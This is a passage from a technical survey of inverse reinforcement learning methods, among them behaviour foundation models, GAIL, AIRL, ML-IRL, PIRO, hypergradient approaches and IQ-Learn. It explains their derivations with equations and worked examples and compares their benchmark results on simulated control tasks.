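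Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) used this for imitation in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*. They pretrained models on data from undirected exploration in four simulated environments: a maze, a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped. They then gave each method one demonstration of each of 21 tasks and repeated every experiment with 20 random seeds. The score is the imitator's return as a percentage of the expert's.

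| Method | Time per demonstration | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3 h 14 min | 30.9 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, rewarding the expert's data (TD3-IL) | 7 h 3 min | 70.0 |
| Pretrained model, rewarding the states the expert visited | under 5 s | 68.8 |
| Pretrained model, choosing $z$ to fit the expert's actions | 1 min | 68.2 |
| Pretrained model, moment matching | – | 50.9 |
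| Pretrained model, aiming for the demonstrated state 10 steps ahead | – | 76.6 |

For someone who only wants a policy, this is a large saving with little loss in quality. The result is less encouraging for IRL, since the variant closest to it, moment matching, scored lowest of the four pretrained variants. The highest-scoring variant copies one trajectory and doesn't produce a policy that works elsewhere.

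The times also leave out pretraining. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026), pretraining one such model took about 14 hours on a single GPU. If that is typical, pretraining takes about as long as two runs of the offline reinforcement learning method in the table, although the hardware may differ. A nested loop that tries hundreds of rewards could save that much time within a single inference, provided the model is accurate for all of them.

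*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses successor features without pretraining. As in the primal form of the game, the reward that best separates the expert from the current policy has weights proportional to $\psi^E-\psi^\pi$, the difference between their average successor features from the starting states. The algorithm computes these weights directly and takes a small step to improve the policy. The current policy's Q-function is its successor features times the weights, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn a new Q-function when the weights change. The whole procedure is a single reinforcement learning run.

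Jain and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten simulated control tasks with ten random seeds, one million interactions per run and one demonstration that contained states but no actions. Its mean normalized return was 16% higher than that of its competitors, including methods that received the expert's actions. A run took about 2.5 hours on one GPU. The saving applies within that run, and a new expert requires a new run. They acknowledge that successor features don't solve the exploration problem.

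Both approaches can match the expert only on rewards that their features can express. Jain and colleagues learn the features along with the policy and hope that they span the expert's reward. In a forward-backward model, the reward affects the policy only through $z_r$. If two docks are equally common in the training data and have nearly the same $B$, but one has reward 1 and the other −1, their contributions to $z_r$ almost cancel, leaving the policy with almost no information about which dock to visit. Pirotta and colleagues note that because of such errors, even unlimited demonstrations may not lead to an optimal policy.

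The pretraining data must also contain the relevant states. If exploration misses the expert's leaf in the million-leaf tree, a reward placed there adds nothing to the average that defines $z_r$. Reward-free exploration theory, covered in the section on data and computation, studies how much data is enough for every possible reward. Coverage is especially important in IRL because the outer loop may produce rewards that nobody would design. If the planner returns a poor policy for one of them, that policy distorts the reward update just as an unfinished inner loop does.

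Later work has extended what pretrained models can do. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) describes the earlier forward-backward models as effective only on toy problems and fairly simple locomotion. On some benchmarks, its improved version matches offline reinforcement learning trained on a single task with full access to the rewards. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a humanoid body that are competitive with task-specific methods. *P-BFM* (2026) adds perception of the terrain, so the same $z$ can produce different movements on different ground. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) studies how to adapt a pretrained model quickly to a particular task.

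Changes in the dynamics remain a problem, because $F$ predicts visits under the dynamics of the pretraining data. If the door to the robot's dock starts to jam, a learned reward may still be correct, but the planner's predictions are out of date. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* studies imitation under such changes and argues for a more robust way to infer the task from the demonstrations.

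## Single-loop and bilevel optimization

A pretrained planner reduces the computation needed for each forward problem, but the problem must still be solved for every candidate reward. Single-loop methods alternate between small improvements to the policy and small changes to the reward, without ever fully solving the forward problem.

These methods treat IRL as a bilevel problem, which is an optimization problem with a second one in its constraint:

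$$\max_\theta\;L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\big\{J(\pi,r_\theta)+\mathcal{H}(\pi)\big\}.$$

The outer level fits the demonstrations, and the inner level requires the policy to be optimal for the reward.

Most of the guarantees below concern stationary points, where the gradient of $L$ is zero. A stationary point may be a global optimum, a local optimum or a saddle point. When rewards are linear, $L$ is concave and every stationary point is a global optimum, but this is generally not true when the reward is a neural network. Even a global optimum is only the best fit to the demonstrations, and rewards that differ from it by shaping fit equally well.

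### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL, uses a classifier, called the discriminator, in place of a reward function. Given a state-action pair, the discriminator returns the probability $D(s,a)$ that the pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The policy's reward is $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, which is higher for behaviour that resembles the expert's. Each round updates the discriminator on new trajectories and then takes one policy step with TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that TRPO limits the difference between successive policies to avoid unstable updates.

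The best discriminator for a given policy is $D=d^E/(d^E+d^\pi)$, where $d^E$ and $d^\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. Substituting this into the classification objective leaves the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which is zero only when they are equal. A policy with zero divergence therefore earns as much as the expert under every reward, not just those built from a chosen list of features. The method comes from an IRL problem with a convex penalty on the reward, as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) explains. If the reward can be any function of state and action, one can swap the order of the two optimizations and search for the policy directly.

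Suppose the diner picks café A 80% of the time and the learner picks it 50% of the time. The best discriminator returns $0.8/1.3\approx0.62$ for café A and $0.2/0.7\approx0.29$ for café B, so the rewards are 0.96 and 0.34, and the learner starts to pick café A more often. Once it also picks café A 80% of the time, the discriminator returns 0.5 for both cafés and both rewards are 0.69. Training a new policy on this final reward would not steer it towards either café. GAIL avoids solving a forward problem in every round, but its reward is only a training signal and becomes uninformative when training succeeds.

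Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the alternating updates and aim to recover a usable reward. Their method, AIRL, builds the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5 and $f$ must equal $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. For the diner, $f$ is $\ln0.8$ for café A and $\ln0.2$ for café B. The difference is $\ln4$, which is the correct weight.

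When there is more than one step, $\log\pi_E$ equals $Q-V$ and so depends on everything that happens later. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward $g(s)$ and a shaping term $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, and keeps only $g$. This works only if the true reward depends on the state alone, as *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) points out. Fu and colleagues report that AIRL's rewards carried over to changed dynamics much better than those of earlier methods.

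Adversarial training can be unstable. If the discriminator becomes too accurate, $D$ and therefore the reward are close to zero for everything the learner does, which gives the learner no direction for improvement. The two players can also push each other away from the solution. Let $p$ be the learner's chance of picking café A, and suppose the payoff is $\theta(0.8-p)$ with no entropy bonus. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, $p$ rises by $0.1\theta$ and $\theta$ rises by $0.1(0.8-p)$. The solution is $p=0.8$ and $\theta=0$, but each round multiplies the squared distance from it by 1.01, so the distance doubles about every 140 rounds until $p$ reaches 0 or 1. Smaller steps slow this movement away from the solution but don't reverse it.

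An entropy bonus can stop the spiral because it gives the policy's objective a peak. With a temperature of 1, the same updates converge to $p=0.8$ and $\theta=\ln4$ from nearby starting points.

### One policy step and one reward step

The maximum-likelihood algorithm of Zeng and colleagues, ML-IRL, keeps this entropy bonus and learns an explicit reward. Each round has four steps:

```
compute the soft Q-function of the current policy π_k under reward r_θ
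set the new policy π_{k+1}(a|s) proportional to exp Q(s,a)
sample one trajectory from the expert's data and one from π_{k+1}
θ ← θ + α × (reward gradients summed along the expert's trajectory
             − reward gradients summed along the policy's trajectory)
```

The last step updates the reward with the likelihood gradient, computed using the latest policy instead of the optimal one. The policy can keep up with a slowly changing reward, by the earlier error bound. The policy therefore takes a full step in every round, while the reward uses a step size of $\alpha=\alpha_0/K^\sigma$. Here $K$ is the planned number of rounds and $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1, so the reward changes more slowly in longer runs.

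The choice of $\sigma$ balances two sources of error. Reward gradients are bounded, so $\theta$ moves by at most a constant times $K^{-\sigma}$ per round, and the policy's lag behind the reward settles at a similar size. But small steps also slow the climb. Each round raises $L$ by roughly $\alpha$ times the squared gradient, and $L$ can't exceed zero, so the average squared gradient from this source is at most about $1/(\alpha K)$, or $K^{\sigma-1}$. The sum of $K^{-\sigma}$ and $K^{\sigma-1}$ shrinks fastest when $\sigma=1/2$, which gives the rate that Zeng and colleagues prove:

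$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2=O(K^{-1/2}).$$

Ignoring constants, each term falls to 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. With $\sigma=1/4$ or $\sigma=3/4$, the larger term would still be 0.1. The bound is on the squared gradient, so halving the gradient itself can take 16 times as many rounds.

The proof assumes that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with $\theta$. It also assumes that under any policy the agent can get from every state to every other, and that its starting state soon stops affecting where it is. This excludes environments that contain a ditch with no way out. The learner must also know the exact soft Q-function of each policy. Under these conditions, the algorithm approaches a stationary point of the likelihood for non-linear rewards and a global optimum for linear ones.

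Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on simulated MuJoCo robots with one expert trajectory per task and six random seeds. They used a few Soft Actor-Critic updates in place of the exact Q-function. The table compares ML-IRL with GAIL and f-IRL, which learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state.

| Robot | GAIL | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state-only reward | ML-IRL, state-action reward | Expert |
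|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,302 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 1,113 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 1,154 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 3,016 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The better version of ML-IRL reached between 84% and 101% of the expert's score. It led GAIL by a wide margin on most robots, but its lead over f-IRL was 9% on the ant and less than 3% elsewhere. Behavioural cloning scored close to zero on three of the five robots. Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out of this comparison because it performed poorly even after extensive tuning.

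They then tested whether the learned rewards transfer. The expert controlled one simulated ant, and the learner had to control another with different dynamics. In the first test, the learner ran IRL on the second ant using demonstrations from the first. In the second test, it learned a reward on the first ant and then used that reward to train a new policy on the second ant.

| Method | Demonstrations transferred | Reward transferred |
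|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −5 | 130 |
| f-IRL | 189 | 156 |
| ML-IRL, state-only reward | 222 | 188 |
| Training on the true reward | 320 | 320 |

The reward learned by ML-IRL was the best of the three, but it recovered only 59% of the score available with the true reward. Running IRL again on the new ant with the old demonstrations recovered 69%. IQ-Learn, a method that learns a Q-function instead of a reward, scored below zero in both tests. Researchers disagree about its rewards, for reasons covered in a later section.

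### Learning from a fixed dataset

Every round of ML-IRL collects a new trajectory, so the algorithm can't run on recorded data alone. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng et al., 2023) removes this limitation with an offline version that fits a model of the transition rule to recorded data and solves the inner problem inside that model. It keeps the policy conservative by imposing a penalty $u(s,a)$ that grows with the model's uncertainty.

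The formula of Cao and colleagues gives a simple way to see what model error does. Hold the expert's policy and the value function $v$ fixed. If the model's transition rule is $\hat P$ instead of the true $P$, the reward that explains the expert changes by

$$\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,v(s').$$

When $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, state values can differ by up to about 100. A model that puts 5% of the probability on the worst state instead of the best one then changes the inferred reward by almost 5, when the largest true reward is 1. The fit to the demonstrations remains perfect, so the error can't be detected from the likelihood.

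The penalty discourages the policy from exploiting parts of the model that rest on little data. It doesn't remove the bias in the reward, because the policy depends only on the difference $r-u$. Where the penalty exceeds the expert's own caution, the learned reward must be too high to compensate. The reward is therefore most reliable where the data are dense and the model error and penalty are small.

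### Neural rewards and approximate Q-functions

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, drop the assumption of an exact Q-function and look for conditions under which a neural reward reaches a global optimum. They represent both the reward and the Q-function with networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units, and analyse two algorithms. The first has a short inner loop that updates the Q-function $k+2$ times in round $k$. The second updates the Q-function once per round and uses separate step sizes for the Q-function and the reward, chosen so that the Q-function changes faster.

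Approximating the Q-function with neural networks makes the guarantees much weaker. Apart from an error that shrinks as the networks get wider, the bound on the average squared gradient falls as $K^{-1/4}$ for the short inner loop and $K^{-1/8}$ for the single loop. Reducing this part of the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds with the short inner loop and 100 million times as many with the single loop, compared with 100 times when the Q-function is exact. However, the short inner loop makes about $K^2/2$ Q-function updates in $K$ rounds, so the two bounds shrink at the same rate as the number of updates grows. The theory therefore doesn't show that the single loop needs fewer updates. Both are upper bounds, and actual runs may converge much faster.

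The argument for a global optimum requires a very wide network. If such a network's weights stay close to their random starting values, its output is almost linear in those weights. For a fixed policy, the objective is then concave up to an error of order $m^{-1/2}$, where $m$ is the network's width. A stationary point is approximately a global optimum of the likelihood when $m$ is finite, and becomes exactly one as $m$ goes to infinity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the need for large width as a limitation.

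Their final bound limits the difference in likelihood between the learned reward and the true one, not the difference between the rewards themselves. A shaped reward can have the same likelihood as the true one, so the bound does not show that the true reward is recovered, although they describe the result that way. The 2022 theorem covers non-linear rewards as well and needs linearity only for the global optimum, although they say its guarantee holds only for linear rewards.

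The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, which are too narrow to test the theory. In each round, the policy and Q-function warm-started from the previous round's networks and trained for ten more episodes, and then the reward network took one gradient step. With one expert trajectory and three random seeds, the method reached 91% of the expert's score on Hopper, almost 100% on HalfCheetah, 97% on Walker and 83% on Ant. Without the warm start, the learner would have to solve each forward problem from scratch in ten episodes.

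### Limiting the size of each reward update

A reward step can lower the likelihood even when the policy is optimal. For the single choice of café, the average log-likelihood is $0.8\theta-\ln(1+e^\theta)$. A gradient step with step size 20 moves $\theta$ from 0 to 6 and lowers the average log-likelihood from −0.69 to −1.20.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, try to guarantee that no update lowers the likelihood. They hold the policy at $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is optimal for the current reward, and define

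$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)=J(\pi_E,r_\theta)-J(\pi_{\text{old}},r_\theta)-\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

This function equals $L$ at the current reward and has the same gradient there. Elsewhere it is too optimistic, because the best policy for a new reward earns at least as much as the old policy does. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$L(\theta)\;\ge\;\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)-C\,\varepsilon(\theta),$$

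where $\varepsilon(\theta)$ is the largest change in the reward at any state and action. Their procedure, trust region reward optimization, picks the reward that maximizes the right-hand side, solves the forward problem for it, and repeats. The likelihood can't fall, since the two sides are equal at the current reward. The guarantee assumes exact policy optimization, so in theory this is a nested loop again. It also doesn't ensure a global optimum, because a sequence of improvements can end at a local one.

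The size of the constant $C$ causes a more serious problem. With two actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, $C$ is about 1.1 billion. Changing the reward by at most $\varepsilon$ changes $\ell_{\text{old}}$ by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $200\varepsilon$. The penalty always exceeds the gain, so the right-hand side is largest when the reward doesn't change. This holds for any discount factor and number of actions, because $C$ is at least $2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$. If we follow the procedure literally, the likelihood never falls, but only because the reward never changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is often too large and that the search may need a wider range when the bound peaks at the old reward.

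The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces $C$ with an adjustable coefficient and measures the change in reward on sampled state-action pairs. The coefficient increases when the reward changes by more than a target amount and decreases when it changes by less. Each round runs several Soft Actor-Critic updates and several reward steps. With one of each per round and no penalty, PIRO reduces to ML-IRL. The guarantee doesn't cover these approximations, so the evidence for PIRO is experimental. The following scores are averages over five runs with a single expert trajectory.

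| Task | GAIL | AIRL | ML-IRL | PIRO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 997 | 991 | 5,383 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 508 | 281 | 5,573 | 5,955 | 5,501 |
| Walker | 4,158 | 73 | 4,795 | 5,644 | 5,525 |
| Hopper | 3,536 | 14 | 3,316 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,299 | 2,251 | 11,873 | 12,587 | 12,266 |
| Ant in a small maze | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 25.7 | 35.6 |
| Seconds per iteration | 3–14 | 5–8 | 93–166 | 96–178 | – |

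PIRO outperforms ML-IRL by a moderate margin on the standard robots and a large one in the maze, although its training still fluctuated there. Each PIRO iteration takes slightly longer than an ML-IRL iteration and many times longer than a GAIL iteration, but GAIL learned poor policies on several tasks.

These comparisons depend heavily on the setup. On the ant, f-IRL scored 4,572 in the tests by Zeng and colleagues but 980 in those by Chen and colleagues, although the expert score was the same in both. Chen and colleagues standardized the batch sizes and training steps, which may have put some baselines at a disadvantage. The evidence that ML-IRL and PIRO imitate well from one trajectory is strong, but the exact ranking of methods is much less certain.

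### Differentiating through the inner solution

ML-IRL can skip differentiating through the planner only because the likelihood contains the optimal value of the inner problem, so the envelope theorem applies. With a different outer objective, a change in the reward can affect that objective by changing the policy, and the learner must account for that effect when it computes the gradient, which is called the hypergradient.

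Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) study such a case in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*. One of their examples is a robot that opens doors in a maze for a person whose destination it doesn't know. The inner level infers the person's reward from their behaviour, and the outer level adjusts the robot's behaviour to maximize the robot's own reward. These are different objectives, so the envelope theorem doesn't apply. The algorithm estimates the necessary second derivatives by shifting all the parameters at once in a random direction and comparing gradients. The computation then grows linearly with the trajectory's length instead of quadratically. Mao and colleagues prove convergence at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$, but nothing in their setup makes the outer objective concave, so this doesn't guarantee a global optimum.

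The implicit function theorem gives the general formula. Let $\omega$ be the policy's parameters, $G(\omega,\theta)$ the inner loss and $F(\omega)$ the outer loss. At the inner solution $\omega^*(\theta)$, the gradient $\nabla_\omega G$ is zero, and it has to remain zero when $\theta$ changes. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\nabla^2_{\omega\omega}G\,\frac{d\omega^*}{d\theta}+\nabla^2_{\omega\theta}G=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\nabla_\theta F=-\big(\nabla^2_{\omega\theta}G\big)^\top\big(\nabla^2_{\omega\omega}G\big)^{-1}\nabla_\omega F.$$

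One needs only the vector $x$ that solves $(\nabla^2_{\omega\omega}G)\,x=\nabla_\omega F$, not the inverse matrix itself. But this linear system has one equation for each policy parameter. Its matrix fills 800 megabytes for 10,000 parameters and 8 terabytes for a million.

In *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to solve the system. They prove that if the inner problem is solved exactly and the policy class is rich enough, the matrix $\nabla^2_{\omega\omega}G$ is proportional to the policy's Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix is the expected discounted sum of $g_tg_t^\top$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the action at step $t$, so computing it requires only first derivatives.

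This is because the value a policy loses, compared with the optimal policy, is proportional to the relative entropy between the two policies' action choices, averaged over the states the losing policy visits. Near the optimum, the Fisher matrix gives the curvature of this relative entropy. For the single café choice, where $\omega$ is the log-odds of picking café A, both matrices equal $p(1-p)$.

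To save memory, Sevriukov and colleagues pass the vectors $g_t$ one at a time to a sketch, a compressed matrix that keeps only $m$ rows. With 10,000 parameters and $m=64$, the sketch has 640,000 entries instead of the full matrix's 100 million. They also add a small multiple of the identity matrix to stabilize the solution.

They use this hypergradient to maximize the likelihood, where its benefit is less obvious. Under the conditions of their theorem, the envelope theorem already gives the same gradient in the simpler form of a difference between two averages. In the café example, both methods give $0.8-p$. Solving the linear system can help only when the policy class is too small or the inner problem is not fully solved, and in those cases the Fisher matrix is itself an approximation.

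In the experiments, each method had 24 hours to learn a reward for CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and for a linear-quadratic control task. The researchers then trained a policy from scratch on each learned reward. The negative log-likelihood measures how badly that policy predicts the expert's actions, and the rank correlation measures how closely the learned reward's ranking of trajectories matches the true reward's.

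| Task and method | Seconds per outer iteration | Negative log-likelihood | True return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, ML-IRL | 510 | 331 | 500 | 0.892 |
| CartPole, full Fisher matrix | 1,464 | 282 | 500 | 0.901 |
| CartPole, sketch | 1,132 | 183 | 500 | 0.870 |
| Linear-quadratic, ML-IRL | 54 | 248 | −25.4 | 0.908 |
| Linear-quadratic, full Fisher matrix | 1,038 | 285 | −36.8 | 0.953 |
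| Linear-quadratic, sketch | 996–1,317 | 252 | −28.6 | 0.972 |

On the linear-quadratic task, an outer iteration with the sketch takes at least 18 times as long as one of ML-IRL, so in 24 hours ML-IRL can complete about 1,600 iterations and the sketched method fewer than 90. The sketched method learns a reward that ranks trajectories better, but the policy trained on that reward does slightly worse than ML-IRL's (the expert's return is −23.2). On CartPole, the sketch fits the expert's actions much better but ranks trajectories slightly worse, and every method reaches the expert's return of 500.

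Sketching changes the running time much less than the memory needed for the Fisher matrix. On the linear-quadratic task, the fastest sketch is only 4% quicker than the full matrix, so the linear system can't account for most of the difference in running time from ML-IRL. The inner loop is the more likely cause, because the Fisher methods try to solve the forward problem in every outer iteration, while ML-IRL takes only a partial step. The timings come from one to eight runs per method.

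## Learning a Q-function in place of a reward

Single-loop methods store both a reward and a policy, and they have to change the reward slowly so that the policy can adapt. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by storing only a soft Q-function. The softmax of the Q-function is the policy, and solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward gives the reward for which that policy is optimal. Every Q-function therefore solves the forward problem for some reward, so a search over Q-functions doesn't need a planner.

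### From a reward to a Q-function

The derivation starts from a game between a reward and a policy, which *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* sets out with costs in place of rewards:

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[r(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]-\psi(r).$$

The averages are over the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, and the average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy bonus. The reward can be any function of state and action, and the regularizer $\psi$ is a convex penalty on it. Dropping $\psi$ and substituting the policy's best response turns the expression into $1-\gamma$ times the log-likelihood from the nested loop.

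Garg and colleagues change variables from rewards to Q-functions. For a policy $\pi$, write $V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)]$. The inverse soft Bellman operator is

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

It returns the reward for which $Q$ is the soft Q-function of $\pi$. For a fixed policy, it maps Q-functions to rewards one to one. Let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs when $\pi$ picks the next action. The definition then reads $r=Q-\gamma P^\pi(Q-\log\pi)$, or

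$$(I-\gamma P^\pi)\,Q=r-\gamma P^\pi\log\pi.$$

The matrix on the left has an inverse when $\gamma<1$, so each reward comes from exactly one Q-function.

Replacing $r$ with $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q$ therefore loses nothing, and it simplifies the learner's term. Averaged over the learner's actions, $r-\log\pi$ becomes $V^\pi(s)$ minus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Along a trajectory, these values cancel as they did in the likelihood, and only the starting state remains:

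$$\mathcal{J}(\pi,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\Big[Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^\pi(s')\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s_0)\big]-\psi(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q).$$

The learner's occupancy measure has disappeared, so the formula no longer needs the states that the learner would visit.

The last step removes the policy. For a fixed Q-function, $V^\pi(s)$ equals $\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$ minus the relative entropy between $\pi$ and the softmax policy, so it is largest when $\pi$ is the softmax policy. Since $V^\pi$ enters the first two terms with a minus sign, minimizing over the policy means making $V^\pi$ as large as possible, and the softmax policy does this in all states at once.

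The regularizer must not reverse this preference. Garg and colleagues use regularizers of the form $\psi(r)=\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[r-\phi(r)]$, where $\phi$ is concave. The first and last terms then combine into the expert's average of $\phi(r)$, and if $\phi$ never decreases, the softmax policy is still the best response. With $V^*(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$, the whole problem becomes

$$\max_Q\;\mathcal{J}^*(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\Big[\phi\Big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')\Big)\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_0)\big].$$

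For example, suppose a state has two actions with Q-values $\ln4$ and 0, both leading to a state of value 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. The softmax policy picks the first action 80% of the time. The implied rewards are $\ln4-0.9=0.486$ and $0-0.9=-0.9$. If the next state had value 2 instead, the same Q-values would give the same policy, but the rewards would be −0.414 and −1.8. The next state's value is computed from the Q-values there, so an error in those changes the inferred reward even if the policy in the current state is correct.

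### Where the objective is concave

$V^*$ is convex in the Q-values, so subtracting it gives a concave function. Applying a concave, non-decreasing $\phi$ and then subtracting $V^*(s_0)$ both preserve concavity. $\mathcal{J}^*$ is therefore concave if the learner stores a separate Q-value for each state-action pair, just as the likelihood is concave for linear rewards.

This result doesn't carry over to a neural network. The objective is still concave in the Q-values, but the Q-values are not linear in the network's weights, so the objective can have local optima in the weights. The concavity proof also needs $\phi$ to be non-decreasing, and with the regularizer that Garg and colleagues mostly use, $\phi$ decreases for large rewards. They show that the game still has a unique solution, because the rewards at the solution lie in the range where $\phi$ increases. Outside that range, the objective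 may not be concave.

In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) add that the objective can be far from smooth. Without the entropy bonus, $V^*$ becomes the largest Q-value in each state, which has a kink wherever two actions tie for the largest value. They argue that this is why IQ-Learn depends so heavily on regularization. Their method makes small policy updates against a worst-case Q-function and did about as well as IQ-Learn on three small control tasks.

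### What the regularizer does

With no regularizer at all, the solution must match the expert's occupancy exactly. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* points out that this is useless with a finite set of demonstrations, because the learner could never enter a state-action pair that the data happen to lack. A regularizer replaces exact matching with a distance between the two occupancy measures:

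$$\text{distance}(d^\pi,d^E)=\max_r\;\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[\phi(r)]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r].$$

The learner minimizes this distance minus its entropy bonus. Each restriction on the reward gives a different distance.

| Restriction on the reward | Resulting distance | How IQ-Learn enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Between $-R$ and $R$ | $2R$ times the total variation distance | Bounds the Q-function |
| Changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between inputs | $K$ times the Wasserstein-1 distance | Penalizes steep gradients |
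| Penalty of $r^2/(4\alpha)$ on the expert's data | $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence | Adds a squared term to the objective |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the occupancies. Wasserstein-1 is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one occupancy into the other. GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence also fits this scheme, with $\phi(r)=\log(2-e^{-r})$.

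The chi-squared case has $\phi(r)=r-r^2/(4\alpha)$, which increases only up to $r=2\alpha$. For each state-action pair, the best reward maximizes $d^E\phi(r)-d^\pi r$. Setting the derivative to zero and substituting the result gives

$$r=2\alpha\Big(1-\frac{d^\pi}{d^E}\Big),\qquad\text{distance}=\alpha\sum_{s,a}\frac{(d^\pi-d^E)^2}{d^E}.$$

The reward is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner and negative where the expert goes less often. Dividing by $d^E$ makes the distance very sensitive to behaviour that is rare in the demonstrations. If the expert picks café B 20% of the time and the learner picks it 50% of the time, café B contributes $0.3^2/0.2=0.45$ to the sum. If the expert's share were 1% and the learner's 31%, the same 30-point gap would contribute 9.

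The penalty also changes the answer. In the single choice of café, the expert picks café A 80% of the time, and the correct weight is $\ln4\approx1.39$.

| | Learner picks café A | Reward for café A | Reward for café B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty, $\alpha=0.5$ | 68% | 0.15 | −0.60 | 0.75 |
| Weak penalty, $\alpha=5$ | 78% | 0.25 | −1.01 | 1.26 |
| Limit of no penalty | 80% | 0.28 | −1.11 | 1.39 |

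The entropy bonus keeps the learner slightly more random than the expert, and the reward comes from this remaining difference. If the learner matched the expert exactly at a finite $\alpha$, the formula would give both cafés a reward of zero. The penalty also sets the level of the reward, so that the expert's average reward is zero in every row, but the diner's choices would fit any other level equally well.

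The regularizer acts only on the expert's data, so it does not constrain actions that the expert never took. With a tabular Q-function, lowering the Q-values of those actions always improves the objective, so these values and the rewards they imply fall without limit. Garg and colleagues found training on continuous control more stable when they applied the regularizer to the learner's states too. *LS-IQ* (2023) shows that this modified regularizer measures the chi-squared divergence between the expert and a mixture of expert and learner. However, it depends on the policy, so the softmax formula no longer gives the best response. *RIZE* (2025) makes the regularizer adaptive, while *SPRINQL* (2024) uses one that makes the objective non-concave and therefore optimizes a concave lower bound.

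### The algorithm with discrete actions

When the actions form a short list, $V^*$ is a sum that the learner can compute exactly, and one network is enough:

```
initialize the Q-network
repeat
    draw transitions (s, a, s') from the demonstrations
    online version only: draw as many again from the learner's own episodes
    for every state drawn, compute V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)
    J ← average of φ(Q(s,a) − γV(s')) over the demonstrations
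        − average of V(s) − γV(s') over all the transitions drawn
    change the network's weights to increase J
return the policy softmax(Q) and the reward Q(s,a) − γV(s')
```

Garg and colleagues report that implementing this takes fewer than 15 lines of code on top of a standard deep Q-learning program. The returned reward depends on the next state, so computing it for a new action requires taking a step in the environment or using a model of the dynamics. Averaging it over next states gives the ordinary reward $r(s,a)$.

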